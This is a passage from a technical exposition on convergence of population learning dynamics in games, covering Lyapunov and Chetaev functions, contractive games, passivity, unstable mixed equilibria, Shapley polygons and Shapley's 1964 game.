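If F is the gradient of a potential f, the contractive inequality says that f is concave. Contractive games keep the useful consequences of concavity without requiring a potential. Rock-paper-scissors has no potential for any positive w and l, because its payoff vectors circle the equilibrium, and a gradient has no net circulation around a loop. A small change to the payoffs usually destroys a potential, because a potential depends on exact equalities, but a strictly concave potential game remains strictly contractive after a small enough change. Transport researchers used this fact around 1980 to model roads where drivers on one route delay drivers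 on another more than they are delayed in return.

Two populations that only play each other can never form a strictly contractive game. A change z in the state consists of the two populations' changes, z¹ and z². Since neither population's payoffs depend on its own state, every term of z·DF(x)z contains an entry of z¹ multiplied by an entry of z². Reversing the sign of z¹ therefore reverses the sign of the expression. If the expression is never positive, it is never negative either, so it is always zero. Hofbauer and Sandholm extend the argument to any number of populations.

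A finite game in mixed strategies has the same structure, since each player's payoffs to pure strategies depend only on the other players' strategies. Rosen's strict inequality therefore fails in every such game, whatever the weights. The inequality can be strict only if people compete with others in their own population, as drivers do on a shared road.

### Why no single function works

Let x* be an equilibrium of a contractive game. Adding the equilibrium inequality at x* to the contractive inequality gives

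(x* − y)·F(y) ≥ 0 for every state y.

Geometrically, the payoff vector at y always makes an acute or right angle with the line from y to x*.

However, most dynamics don't move exactly along the payoff vector. They usually satisfy a weaker condition called positive correlation, which requires x'·F(x) > 0 whenever the state is moving, so the direction of motion is less than 90 degrees from the payoff vector. In a potential game, this makes the potential a Lyapunov function, because x'·F(x) is the rate at which the potential rises. In a contractive game, a direction within 90 degrees of the payoff vector can lead away from the equilibrium, so positive correlation alone does not yield a Lyapunov function.

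Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore build the function from the rule people use to switch. Write E_i = F_i(x) − x·F(x) for the excess payoff of strategy i, its payoff minus the population average. Suppose people switch to strategy i at a rate τ_i that depends only on the excess payoffs, and let λ be the sum of these rates. Then

x_i' = τ_i − λ·x_i.

The state moves toward the target τ/λ at a speed proportional to λ.

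The switching rule is integrable if τ is the gradient of some scalar function γ. This holds when each rate τ_i depends only on strategy i's excess payoff, since one can integrate each rate separately. The candidate Lyapunov function is γ applied to the current excess payoffs, Γ(x) = γ(E(x)).

By the chain rule, Γ changes at the rate Σ_i τ_i·E_i'. Each E_i' equals the i-th entry of DF(x)x' minus x·DF(x)x' minus x'·F(x). Because τ − λx = x', the sum simplifies to

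dΓ/dt = x'·DF(x)x' − λ·x'·F(x).

The contractive condition makes x'·DF(x)x' zero or negative, and positive correlation makes λ·x'·F(x) positive away from rest points, so Γ falls until the state reaches equilibrium. The proof assumes that τ is Lipschitz and that τ·E > 0 whenever some strategy earns more than the average. The second assumption guarantees positive correlation and makes the rest points exactly the Nash equilibria.

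The Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic (1950) is the simplest example. People switch to each above-average strategy at a rate equal to its excess payoff, so τ_i = [E_i]₊, where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. Here Γ is half the sum of the squares [E_i]₊², and x'·F(x) equals 2Γ. Since λ is at least √(2Γ), the quantity 1/√(2Γ) grows at a rate of at least 1, so after time t no strategy has an excess payoff above 1/t, wherever the path began.

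### The proof for best-response dynamics

For best-response dynamics, the function γ is the maximum. Increasing the highest excess payoff raises the maximum at rate 1 and increasing any other leaves it unchanged, so the gradient puts all the weight on the best strategy. This gives

G(x) = max_i F_i(x) − x·F(x),

the population's average regret, which is zero exactly at Nash equilibria.

Let b be the best response toward which the state is moving, so that x' = b − x. By the envelope theorem, G changes at the same rate as (b − x)·F(x) with b held fixed:

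dG/dt = (b − x)·DF(x)x' − x'·F(x) = x'·DF(x)x' − G.

The last step uses the fact that b − x is the velocity, and that (b − x)·F(x) is G. In a contractive game, x'·DF(x)x' is zero or negative, so

dG/dt ≤ −G.

G therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^−t along every solution, and the set of equilibria is a global attractor.

In rock-paper-scissors with w = 2 and l = 1, the payoffs to Rock, Paper and Scissors at the state (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) are −0.1, 1.1 and 0. The average payoff is 0.27, so G, the best payoff minus the average, is 0.83. The state moves toward Paper with velocity (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1). The contractive term contributes −0.43 to the rate of change of G, so G falls at rate 0.83 + 0.43 = 1.26. If w equaled l, the contractive term would be zero and G would fall at a rate equal to its own value, as the sum of regrets does in a finite two-player zero-sum game.

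### Six dynamics and their functions

Hofbauer and Sandholm collect the Lyapunov functions for six dynamics in contractive games. The single-population versions are below, up to constant factors.

| Dynamic | How people switch | Lyapunov function |
|---|---|---|
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | To above-average strategies, at a rate equal to the excess payoff | ½·Σ_i [E_i]₊² |
| Best-response | To a best response | max_i E_i |
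| Logit | By the logit rule with noise ε | ε·log Σ_i e^(E_i/ε) + ε·Σ_i x_i·log x_i |
| Smith | From i to any better j, at a rate equal to the payoff difference | ½·Σ_i Σ_j x_i·[F_j − F_i]₊² |
| Replicator | By imitation, so that x_i' = x_i·E_i | Σ_i x_i*·log(x_i*/x_i), over the strategies in use at x* |
| Projection | In the allowed direction closest to the payoff vector | Σ_i (x_i − x_i*)² |

The Lyapunov function for the logit dynamic is the perturbed regret from the previous section, and it reaches its minimum at the logit rest point, not at a Nash equilibrium.

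In the Smith dynamic, a person's switching rate depends on their current strategy, so the construction from excess payoffs doesn't apply. The function in the table averages how tempted each person is to leave their strategy. As people move to better strategies, they become less tempted, which lowers the average. The change in payoffs contributes x'·DF(x)x', which is again zero or negative. Hofbauer and Sandholm's proof also covers other rules that compare pairs of strategies, as long as the rate of switching from i to j depends only on the payoff difference and on j. Without that restriction, a strategy with a high payoff could lose people faster than one with a low payoff, and convergence can fail.

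The function for the replicator dynamic is the relative entropy of x* with respect to x, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. It is zero only when x = x*. Differentiating gives

d/dt Σ_i x_i*·log(x_i*/x_i) = −Σ_i x_i*·E_i = −(x* − x)·F(x),

which is never positive in a contractive game. The starting state must include every strategy in use at x*, because imitation can't bring back a strategy that nobody uses. In rock-paper-scissors the entropy falls at the rate ½(w − l)·|x − x*|². With w > l every interior path converges. With w = l the entropy is constant, so x_R·x_P·x_S stays constant too and the paths are closed loops around the equilibrium.

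For the projection dynamic, the derivative of half the squared distance to the equilibrium x* is at most (x − x*)·F(x), by the same argument as for gradient dynamics. Away from the edges, the distance to equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors shrinks as e^(−(w−l)t/2), and in the standard game it stays constant.

The replicator and projection dynamics are therefore guaranteed to converge only in strictly contractive games, while the other four converge in every contractive game. The Lyapunov functions for the replicator and projection dynamics also depend on x*, whereas the others use only the current state and payoffs. Sandholm's 2015 survey listed as an open question whether other imitation-based dynamics converge globally in contractive games.

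*Finite Composite Games* (Sorin and Wan, 2015) extends these functions to games that mix large populations with individual players, some of whom can split a quantity, such as a shipment, across several options. Its condition, called dissipativity, has the same form, and the earlier proofs still work because they use only the vector of payoffs or payoff slopes.

### A sensible rule that cycles

Hofbauer and Sandholm show that a rule which is not a gradient can fail even in standard rock-paper-scissors. With w = l = 1, the average payoff is always zero, so excess payoffs equal payoffs. Their rule is

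τ_R = [E_R]₊·g(E_S), τ_P = [E_P]₊·g(E_R), τ_S = [E_S]₊·g(E_P).

The factor g equals 1 when its argument is zero or negative, falls linearly to ε² as the argument rises to ε, and stays at ε² for larger arguments. People switch only to strategies that earn more than the average, as in the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic. But they rarely switch to such a strategy if the one it beats also has a high payoff. For example, they mostly avoid Rock when Rock and Scissors both have high payoffs.

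This rule satisfies positive correlation and its rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria, so it would converge in every potential game. It is not a gradient, because τ_R depends on the payoff to Scissors but τ_S does not depend on the payoff to Rock, and a gradient requires these two cross-effects to be equal. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that in standard rock-paper-scissors the dynamic enters a limit cycle from many starting points when ε is below 1/10.

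At the state (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), most people play Scissors, and Rock, Paper and Scissors earn 0.3, −0.5 and 0.2. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, the share playing Rock rises, the share playing Scissors falls, and half the squared distance to equilibrium falls at rate 0.08. Under the modified rule with ε = 0.05, people ignore Rock and move to Scissors, which is already the most common strategy. The velocity is about (−0.02, −0.06, 0.08), and half the squared distance rises at rate 0.03, even though the inner product of velocity and payoffs, x'·F(x), is still positive at 0.04.

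People stop moving to Scissors only when its payoff drops to about ε. They then switch to Rock and overshoot in the same way. A path heading straight for Rock keeps the ratio of Paper to Scissors constant, so Rock's payoff, x_S − x_P, shrinks but stays positive. When ε is small, the path gets close to the Rock corner before people switch to Paper.

The geometry of the game explains why being a gradient prevents this. In standard rock-paper-scissors, the payoff vector at every state is at a right angle to the line toward the equilibrium, so it gives no inward push. Positive correlation allows motion to either side of the payoff vector, inward or outward, so whether the paths converge depends on which side the switching rule favours.

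Follow the state once around a circle of radius c centred on the equilibrium. Half the squared distance changes at the rate

τ·(x − x*) − λc².

As x goes around the circle, the payoff vector also traces a circle, and each small change in it is proportional to −(x − x*). If τ is the gradient of γ, summing τ·(change in payoffs) around any closed loop gives the total change in γ, which is zero. So τ·(x − x*) averages to zero over the circle, leaving only −λc², and the motion is inward on average.

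Under Hofbauer and Sandholm's cycling rule, people systematically favour the more crowded of two good strategies. This makes the average of τ·(x − x*) positive on circles that are large compared with ε, and the resulting outward push can outweigh the inward pull of −λc².

### Storage and supply

Control theorists prove stability for many feedback systems with a similar idea, which comes from electrical circuits. A circuit with no power source is passive, meaning its stored energy cannot increase faster than power flows into it. If two passive circuits are connected only to each other, any energy that leaves one enters the other, so their total stored energy can't grow.

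Fox and Shamma (2013), in *Population Games, Stable Games, and Passivity*, applied this idea to population games. They treat the game as a system that turns a path of strategies into a path of payoffs p(t), and the learning rule as a system that turns payoffs back into strategies. The supply is x'·p', the product of the rates of change of strategies and payoffs. A learning rule is δ-passive if it has a non-negative storage function S(x, p) such that, for any path of payoffs,

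dS/dt ≤ x'·p'.

In a contractive game, p' = DF(x)x', so the supply is x'·DF(x)x', which is zero or negative. The stored energy of a δ-passive rule therefore cannot grow in such a game.

For best-response dynamics, the storage function is S = max_i p_i − x·p, and the regret calculation above becomes

dS/dt = x'·p' − S.

The same separation works for every integrable rule built from excess payoffs that satisfies positive correlation. The part of the proof about the learning rule does not depend on the game, so one can check a rule once and combine it with any contractive game. *Passivity and Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2018) gives an algebraic test for δ-passivity that uses only the velocity of the dynamic.

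Storage functions can also be added across populations. If one population follows best-response dynamics and another follows the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, the sum of their storage functions falls in any contractive game between them, which separate proofs for the two dynamics would not show.

Passivity methods also allow payoffs to depend on the past. Fox and Shamma covered some games with memory and some rules that forecast payoffs. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First Order Payoff Modifications* (Hankins, Certório and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for payoffs with a first-order correction, which can represent averaging, anticipation or an approximate delay. Passivity matters more once games have memory, because a learning rule that is not passive is unstable in some contractive game with memory, as *Passivity Analysis of Higher Order Evolutionary Dynamics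 and Population Games* (2016) shows.

The argument does not carry over automatically to games with infinitely many strategies. Anderson, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets*, studied a war of attrition, in which players choose how long to wait and the one who waits longer wins a prize. Versions with finitely many waiting times converge to equilibrium, but the version with a continuum of waiting times doesn't. They gave extra conditions under which convergence holds and constructed a continuous variant of the game that satisfies them.

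### Adding friction to the replicator dynamic

The replicator dynamic is not δ-passive, but it satisfies a different energy balance. If x* is an equilibrium at which every strategy is in use, the relative entropy changes at exactly the rate (x − x*)·p, so the dynamic stores all the energy supplied to it. In standard rock-paper-scissors this rate is zero, so the relative entropy stays constant and the paths circle the equilibrium.

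*Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, March 2026) adds the friction that the ordinary replicator dynamic lacks. The ordinary dynamic is equivalent to keeping a running total of each strategy's payoffs and applying the logit rule to the totals. The higher-order version also passes the payoffs through a linear filter and adds the output to the totals. In the simplest case, the output is a fading memory m_i of strategy i's payoff p_i, with m_i' = p_i − m_i.

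They proved that in a contractive game, the dynamic converges locally to any isolated equilibrium where every strategy is in use, provided the filter is strictly passive, meaning that its output lags payoffs oscillating at any frequency by less than a quarter of a cycle. In standard rock-paper-scissors, the ordinary replicator dynamic has eigenvalues ±i/√3 at the equilibrium, so nearby paths circle it. With the fading memory added, all the eigenvalues that govern the strategies have real part −½, and nearby paths spiral into the equilibrium.

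Their global result covers fewer games, namely strictly contractive games with linear payoffs and a symmetric payoff matrix. These games all have a concave potential, so the result excludes rock-paper-scissors with w > l.

In *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (August 2026), Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma proved a converse. If the filter is not passive, some strictly contractive game with three strategies has an equilibrium that is unstable under the dynamic. Unlike the 2016 result, this one does not require the game to have memory. In their example, the filter smooths the payoffs twice in succession, so its output lags fast oscillations by more than a quarter of a cycle. The game is rock-paper-scissors with a win worth about 2.89 and a loss worth about −2.44, after shifting all payoffs by a constant. The ordinary replicator dynamic converges in this game,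 but with the extra signal, which is meant to improve learning, small oscillations around the equilibrium grow by about 5 percent per unit of time.

### One function for many rules, if there is a potential

In a potential game, one function can serve for many switching rules even when payoffs include a forecast. *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs*, from October 2026, proves this for payoffs of the form

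p = F(x) + k·(F(x) − F(q)), q' = λ·(x − q),

where F is the gradient of a strictly concave potential f, k and λ are positive constants, and q is a smoothed record of the state. The extra term raises the payoffs of strategies that have been improving. The Lyapunov function is

L = [max f − f(x)] + k·[f(q) + F(q)·(x − q) − f(x)].

The second bracket is a Bregman divergence, which is zero only when x = q. Differentiating gives

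dL/dt = −x'·p − kλ·(x − q)·(−DF(q))(x − q).

The switching rule affects the derivative of L only through x'·p. For every rule with positive correlation, this term is positive whenever the population is not at rest, so L falls. The paths then converge to the equilibrium if the rule's rest points are exactly the best responses.

The paper's example is a road network with three routes, where the extra term acts as a toll on routes whose delays are growing. If every driver starts on the second route, its delay is 20, while the other two have delays of 5 and 4. At equilibrium, the routes carry ¼, ½ and ¼ of the drivers, and each has a delay of 8. The toll is zero there, so it does not change the equilibrium.

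This method cannot extend to all contractive games. Hofbauer and Sandholm's cycling rule satisfies both conditions (positive correlation and rest points exactly at best responses) but fails to converge in standard rock-paper-scissors, so no single function can prove convergence for all such rules in that game.

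## When every candidate fails: unstable equilibria and what can still be proved

If some paths that start next to an equilibrium move away from it, every candidate Lyapunov function will fail. A short calculation at the equilibrium often shows whether such paths exist, so it is worth doing before searching for a function. When the equilibrium is unstable, Lyapunov functions can still help show where play goes instead.

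### The eigenvalue test

Suppose an equilibrium x* lies away from the edges of the strategy sets and the velocity has continuous derivatives near it. If J is the matrix of these derivatives at x*, a small displacement z from x* changes at approximately the rate Jz.

If every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part, nearby paths converge to x*, though distant paths may not. If some eigenvalue has a positive real part, x* is unstable. If the largest real part is zero, the test is inconclusive. For example, x′ = −x³ and x′ = x³ both have the eigenvalue 0 at the origin, but nearby paths converge to the origin only under the first.

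If the Jacobian at x* has an eigenvalue with positive real part, no Lyapunov function can prove global convergence to x*. Some path other than x* itself then tends to x* as time runs backward. Suppose that a continuous function L fell along every path outside x*. Along this path, L would be close to L(x*) in the distant past and would fall from then on. The path could never return to x*, because L would have to rise back to L(x*).

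If a smooth flow has no eigenvalue with real part zero at x*, the paths that converge to x* fill a surface whose dimension is the number of eigenvalues with negative real part. If any eigenvalue has positive real part, this surface has zero volume, so almost no starting point leads to x*. This argument may not carry over to projected gradient dynamics, because different paths can merge at an edge of the strategy set.

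### A unique equilibrium that repels

Concave payoffs and a unique equilibrium do not prevent instability. Suppose three players choose numbers between −1 and 1, with payoffs

u₁ = −x₁²/2 − c·x₁x₃, u₂ = −x₂²/2 + c·x₁x₂, u₃ = −x₃²/2 + c·x₂x₃,

where c is positive. The best responses are −c·x₃, c·x₁ and c·x₂, cut off at −1 and 1. The second player wants to follow the first, the third wants to follow the second, and the first wants to do the opposite of the third.

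For every c, the origin is the only equilibrium. If x₁ were positive at an equilibrium, then x₂ would be positive, and so would x₃, which would make x₁ negative. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that x₁ cannot be negative. So x₁ is zero, and therefore x₂ and x₃ are too.

Near the origin, gradient and best-response dynamics both follow

x₁′ = −c·x₃ − x₁, x₂′ = c·x₁ − x₂, x₃′ = c·x₂ − x₃.

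The eigenvalues satisfy (λ + 1)³ = −c³, so they are −1 − c and −1 + c/2 ± i·c√3/2. The equilibrium is unstable when c > 2.

With two players, opposing reactions always led to convergence, however strong they were. A third player changes this by adding delay. When a player's best response oscillates, the player's strategy trails behind it by less than a quarter of a cycle. Opposing feedback becomes reinforcing when the lags around the loop add up to half a cycle, which two lags cannot do but three lags of a sixth of a cycle can. At the frequency where this happens, each strategy swings half as far as the best response it follows, so the oscillation sustains itself when c/2 = 1.

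Below this threshold, the plain squared distance is enough for gradient dynamics. With V = ½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²),

dV/dt = −2V + c·(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ − x₁x₃) ≤ −(2 − c)·V,

because the bracket is never more than V. The projection at the edges can only make V fall faster. The gap function gives the same result for best-response dynamics. One set of equal weights therefore proves convergence for every c below 2, and no function can prove it for any c above 2.

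### Chetaev functions

A positive eigenvalue shows that an equilibrium is unstable. A Chetaev function, named after Nikolai Chetaev, who introduced such functions in the 1930s, can also prove instability. Let W be a smooth function that is zero at the equilibrium. The equilibrium is unstable if there are points arbitrarily close to it where W is positive, and if W increases along trajectories at every such point within some fixed distance of the equilibrium.

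Suppose a path starts near the equilibrium at a point where W equals some w > 0. As long as the path stays within the fixed distance, W is at least w. The points within that distance where W ≥ w form a compact set, so W rises at no less than some fixed positive rate. Since W is bounded on that set, the path must eventually go beyond the fixed distance. This holds however close to the equilibrium the path starts.

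For the three players, a suitable function is

R = (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₂ + x₃)² + (x₁ − x₃)².

While no limit binds, R′ = (c − 2)·R, so when c is above 2, R grows exponentially except on the line x₁ = −x₂ = x₃, where it is zero. With c = 3, a distance of 0.001 from this line grows to 0.1 in about 9 units of time. Under best-response dynamics, only paths that start on the line reach the equilibrium.

As c grows, each player's best response approaches −1 or 1, depending on the sign of the strategy that player watches. These limits are the best responses in a three-person matching pennies game that J. S. Jordan studied in 1993. *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation* (Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer, 1995) showed that best-response dynamics in Jordan's game approaches a closed polygon instead of the equilibrium.

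The polygon's six corners are (0, −0.62, −0.38), (0.38, 0, −0.62), (0.62, 0.38, 0) and their negatives. Along each side, the distance to the current target shrinks by a factor of 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and a full lap takes 2.89 units of time.

Noise removes the cycle only if it is large enough. Under the logit rule with noise ε, each best response has slope 1/ε at the centre. This slope replaces c, so the equilibrium is unstable when ε is below ½.

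### Which mixed equilibria are unstable

The eigenvalue test does not apply directly to best-response dynamics at a mixed equilibrium of a finite game because the velocity jumps there. Perturbed best responses remove the jump, and Hofbauer and Hopkins used them to test fully mixed equilibria in all two-player games.

Write Ay for the payoffs to the first player's pure strategies and Bx for those to the second player's. At a perturbed equilibrium,

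J = (1/ε)·QH − I.

Here H has A and B as its off-diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere. Q is block diagonal, with blocks Q₁ and Q₂ that measure how strongly each player's perturbed best response reacts to payoffs. Both blocks are symmetric and are positive definite on vectors whose entries sum to zero, as the changes in a player's probabilities do.

For each eigenvalue μ of QH, J has the eigenvalue μ/ε − 1. The non-zero eigenvalues of QH are the square roots of the non-zero eigenvalues of Q₁AQ₂B, so they come in pairs μ and −μ. If any of them lies off the imaginary axis, then one has a positive real part, and the equilibrium is unstable when ε is small enough.

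In a rescaled zero-sum game, all these eigenvalues are imaginary or zero, so the eigenvalues of J have real part −1 at any noise level. In a rescaled partnership game, these eigenvalues are real, half positive and half negative. Isolated, fully mixed equilibria of partnership games are therefore saddles, unstable for every admissible perturbation when ε is small enough. The simplest case is the coordination game, where J has eigenvalues −1 ± 1/ε.

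All other games with an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium are unstable under at least one perturbation. In such a game, there is a shift ξ in the first player's probabilities and a shift η in the second's with

ξ·Aη > 0 and η·Bξ > 0,

so that each player's shift pays better when the other player shifts too. The vectors Aη and ξ form an acute angle, which means that some symmetric positive definite matrix turns one into the other. Choose the perturbations so that Q₁ turns Aη into ξ and Q₂ turns Bξ into η. Then (ξ, η) is an eigenvector of QH with eigenvalue 1, and 1/ε − 1 is positive for small ε. Only rescaled zero-sum games rule out such a pair of shifts.

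The theorem does not rule out mixed equilibria that are stable under some perturbations. Hofbauer and Hopkins report that Ellison and Fudenberg found examples with three strategies per player, and that a random sample suggested such equilibria are fairly common. When each player has two strategies, the choice of perturbation does not matter, because almost every game is either a rescaled zero-sum game or a rescaled partnership game.

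Hofbauer and Hopkins also conjectured, but could not prove, that the theorem still holds when the only perturbations allowed are those from random payoff shocks. For best-response dynamics without noise, Hofbauer and Sigmund list the conjecture that isolated, fully mixed equilibria are stable only in rescaled zero-sum games.

Convergence can depend on whether a population plays against itself or against another population. Rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 2 and a loss −1 is strictly contractive, so best-response dynamics converges within a single population. If two separate populations play it against each other, the even mix becomes unstable under the logit rule when the noise level ε is below ⅙. Hofbauer and Hopkins prove the same instability for almost all symmetric two-player games with a fully mixed equilibrium, when both players have the same perturbation function and the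 noise is small.

### Saddles of a potential

Potential games always have a function that rises, but it may rise toward an equilibrium that almost no path reaches. In the quadratic game with a = b = 2 on the interval from −1 to 1, the potential is

P = −x²/2 − y²/2 + 2xy.

It equals s² at the point (s, s) and −3s² at (s, −s), so the centre is a saddle. The eigenvalues there are 1 and −3.

Under both gradient and best-response dynamics, the sign of x + y never changes along a path. Paths with x + y > 0 converge to the corner (1, 1), those with x + y < 0 converge to (−1, −1), and only those on the line x = −y converge to the centre. P also rises along that line, from −0.75 at (0.5, −0.5) to 0 at the centre.

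LaSalle's principle alone shows only that every path converges to one of the three equilibria. To find which are unstable, we can use P again as a Chetaev function. P is zero at the centre, positive at points arbitrarily close to it, and increases along paths through those points. A path that starts where P is positive can therefore never converge to the centre. If a potential rises everywhere except at equilibria, the same argument works for any isolated equilibrium that is not a local maximum of the potential.

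When the equilibria form a continuum, one has to test the stability of the whole set. In *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, Bervoets and Faure (2018) proved that, under best-response dynamics in the public good game on a network, a connected set of equilibria that is separate from all the others is an attractor if and only if each of its points is a local maximum of the potential. An attractor here is a set that uniformly attracts all nearby paths, though not necessarily distant ones.

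One of their examples has four players. Player 2 is linked to everyone, and players 3 and 4 are also linked to each other. Each player wants their own effort and their neighbours' efforts to total 1. In one equilibrium, player 2 supplies 1 and the other players supply nothing, and the potential is ½. In the other equilibria, player 1 supplies 1 and players 3 and 4 split an effort of 1 in any proportion, and the potential is 1.

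Suppose player 2 cuts back slightly, to 1 − e, and players 1 and 3 each supply e. This raises the potential from ½ to ½ + e²/2. It can never fall back to ½, so the first equilibrium is unstable. The second set contains only maxima, so it is an attractor, but no single point in it is one, because if players 3 and 4 move to a slightly different split, they stay there.

Bervoets and Faure also show that every network has at least one attractor. If each player in the largest possible group with no links among its members supplies 1, and everyone else supplies nothing, the set of equilibria containing this profile is an attractor.

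Saddles can also be equilibria in pure strategies. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, study congestion games, in which players choose among resources, such as roads, that become more costly as more players use them. The price of anarchy measures the inefficiency of such a game as the ratio of the worst equilibrium's total cost to the lowest possible total cost. The paper proves that, in the examples that show the standard bounds on this ratio are tight, the worst pure equilibria are saddles of the potential. Natural learning dynamics reach these equilibria only from a set of starting points with zero volume, so players would almost never learn to play them, although the bounds remain correct.

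### Convergence from almost every starting point

In smooth potential games, one positive eigenvalue of the Jacobian at each saddle is enough to show that almost every gradient path avoids the saddles. Best-response dynamics in finite potential games have no Jacobian at a mixed equilibrium, so Swenson and colleagues instead measured how fast the potential rises near one to prove that almost every path reaches a pure equilibrium.

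Let d be the distance to a fully mixed equilibrium x*. The potential is flat at x*, so it differs from its value there by at most K·d² for some constant K. But each player's best response is a pure strategy, which is far from x* even when d is tiny. If x* is regular, a non-degeneracy condition that almost every potential game satisfies, the potential therefore rises at a rate of at least k·d for some k > 0.

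Suppose a path converges to x*, and let h be the potential at x* minus its current value. Then h ≤ K·d², and h falls at a rate of at least k·d, which is at least k·√(h/K). So √h falls at a rate of at least k/(2√K), and the path reaches x* in finite time.

Swenson and colleagues also show that in these games the flow cannot compress a set of positive volume into a set of zero volume in finite time. The starting points that reach x* by time T all end up at a single point, so they form a set of zero volume. The union of these sets over T = 1, 2, 3 and so on also has zero volume. For equilibria in which some strategies go unused, the proof projects the paths onto a smaller game in which the equilibrium is fully mixed. A regular game has only finitely many equilibria, so almost every path converges to a pure one.

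In the coordination game where both players earn pq, with p and q between −1 and 1, the best-response path from (0.5, −0.5) reaches the centre after ln 1.5, or about 0.41, units of time. It may then stay there for any length of time before moving to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). From (0.5, −0.4), q crosses zero after 0.34 units of time, while p is still 0.07, and both players then move toward (1, 1) without delay.

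Because of such waiting, no rate of convergence can hold for all paths. But paths that reach a mixed equilibrium are rare, and Swenson and colleagues used this to prove that in any finite potential game, almost every starting point has exactly one solution, and that this solution approaches the set of equilibria exponentially fast. The proof of the exponential rate settled a conjecture by Harris.

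### A function that leads to a cycle

If the equilibrium is unstable, a Lyapunov function can still prove convergence to another set. One example is single-population rock-paper-scissors, again with payoff w for a win and −l for a loss. Let V(x) be the highest payoff available against the current state x.

Under best-response dynamics, the state moves toward a pure strategy b, the current best response. Payoffs are linear in the state, so the payoff to b changes at the rate at which b does against itself minus what it earns now. A strategy draws against itself, which pays zero. Therefore, away from the equilibrium,

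V′ = −V.

V tends to zero whatever w and l are, but at the equilibrium, the even mix, V equals (w − l)/3, which is zero only when w = l. V is larger at every other state because the three payoffs always average (w − l)/3.

With w = 2 and l = 1, the path reaches the equilibrium when V falls to ⅓. From the state (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), where the best payoff is 1.1, this takes ln 3.3, or about 1.19, units of time. The largest possible value of V is 2, so every path arrives within ln 6, or about 1.79. The path turns infinitely often before it arrives. It can't leave afterwards, because V would have to rise above ⅓. The whole strategy set collapses to a point in finite time, which cannot happen in a potential game.

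With w = 1 and l = 2, V is −⅓ at equilibrium. Just outside it, V is slightly above −⅓ and rises toward zero, so V + ⅓ serves as a Chetaev function and the equilibrium is unstable. Even on a path that starts very close to the equilibrium, V reaches about −0.017 after three units of time. If V starts above zero, it falls toward zero. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that |V| is therefore a Lyapunov function. It falls along every path except one that stays at the equilibrium, and these paths approach the set where V = 0.

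This set is a triangle with corners

(4/7, 1/7, 2/7), (2/7, 4/7, 1/7) and (1/7, 2/7, 4/7),

listed in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors. From the first corner, the state moves toward Paper for ln 2 units of time and reaches the second. It then moves toward Scissors and then toward Rock, completing a lap every 2.08 units of time. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer studied this game in detail and proved convergence to such triangles, which they call Shapley polygons. They also found that the time averages of the replicator dynamic approach the same triangle, although the replicator paths themselves spiral out toward the edges of the strategy set.

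The average regret G works as a Lyapunov function for every contractive game, but it fails here. With w = 1 and l = 2, G changes at the rate ½|x′|² − G. Near equilibrium, G is almost zero and ½|x′|² is about ⅓, so G rises.

### More strategies, and the average over a cycle

Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, extended the result to games with any number of strategies arranged in a single cycle, where each strategy beats only the one before it. They first adjusted the payoffs so that every strategy earns zero against itself, which leaves incentives unchanged. If the adjusted game has a fully mixed equilibrium with a negative payoff, that equilibrium is unstable, and almost every path converges to one particular Shapley polygon.

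With three strategies, the set V = 0 is the polygon itself. With more strategies the set is larger, so V alone does not prove convergence to the polygon. Benaïm and colleagues start a path when the best response switches from the last strategy to the first, and follow it until the next such switch. They show that a full lap brings any two paths closer together under a suitable measure of distance, so there can be only one cycle. The exceptions are paths that start where two non-consecutive strategies tie for best, some of which can converge to another equilibrium or, with five or more strategies, to an unstable polygon.

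The time average over a lap gives a definite prediction even though play never settles. In one example from Benaïm and colleagues, the three strategies have different payoffs and the equilibrium is (0.28, 0.31, 0.41), while the average over the cycle is (0.29, 0.34, 0.37). An observer who sees only average play could easily conclude that the players had reached equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues suggest that this explains some laboratory experiments on price competition, in which prices moved in cycles but their average matched the mixed equilibrium.

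Average play can also be far from equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues add a fourth strategy to a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1 and a loss earns −3. The fourth strategy earns −0.1 against each of the original three and 0 against itself, and the others earn 0.1 against it. At the only equilibrium, players use the fourth strategy 85 percent of the time. This equilibrium is a saddle, and play converges to it only from states in which Rock, Paper and Scissors are equally common. From almost every other state, the fourth strategy dies out and play cycles among the other three, using each a third of the time on average.

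### Shapley's game

In 1964, Shapley gave the first known example of a game in which this kind of learning fails to converge. Two players each have three strategies, numbered 1 to 3. The first player earns 1 for matching the second player's number and 0 otherwise. The second player earns 1 by choosing 3 against 1, 1 against 2 or 2 against 3, and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each strategy with probability 1/3.

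Shapley studied fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the other's past choices, taken all together. Suppose both choose 1. The second player gains by switching to 3, then the first player follows to 3, and the second player moves on to 2. Play passes through the pairs

(1,1), (1,3), (3,3), (3,2), (2,2), (2,1)

and then returns to (1,1). Each pair lasts for a run of rounds, and the runs get longer because the players have more and more history to overturn. In the limit, each run of (1,1) is about 9.9 times as long as the previous one. The frequencies of past choices therefore keep swinging and never settle down.

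This failure to converge doesn't depend on exact payoffs or on how the players break ties. Shapley proved it for all games whose payoffs have the same order, with strict inequalities, by showing that each run is at least a fixed multiple of the one before and that these multiples combine to a factor greater than 1 over a full cycle. He also noted that the differential-equation version, which is best-response dynamics on a different time scale, fails to converge.

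Again a simple function shows where the paths go. Let S be the sum of the two players' best available payoffs. On each of the six pairs in the cycle, exactly one player earns 1 and the other earns 0, so
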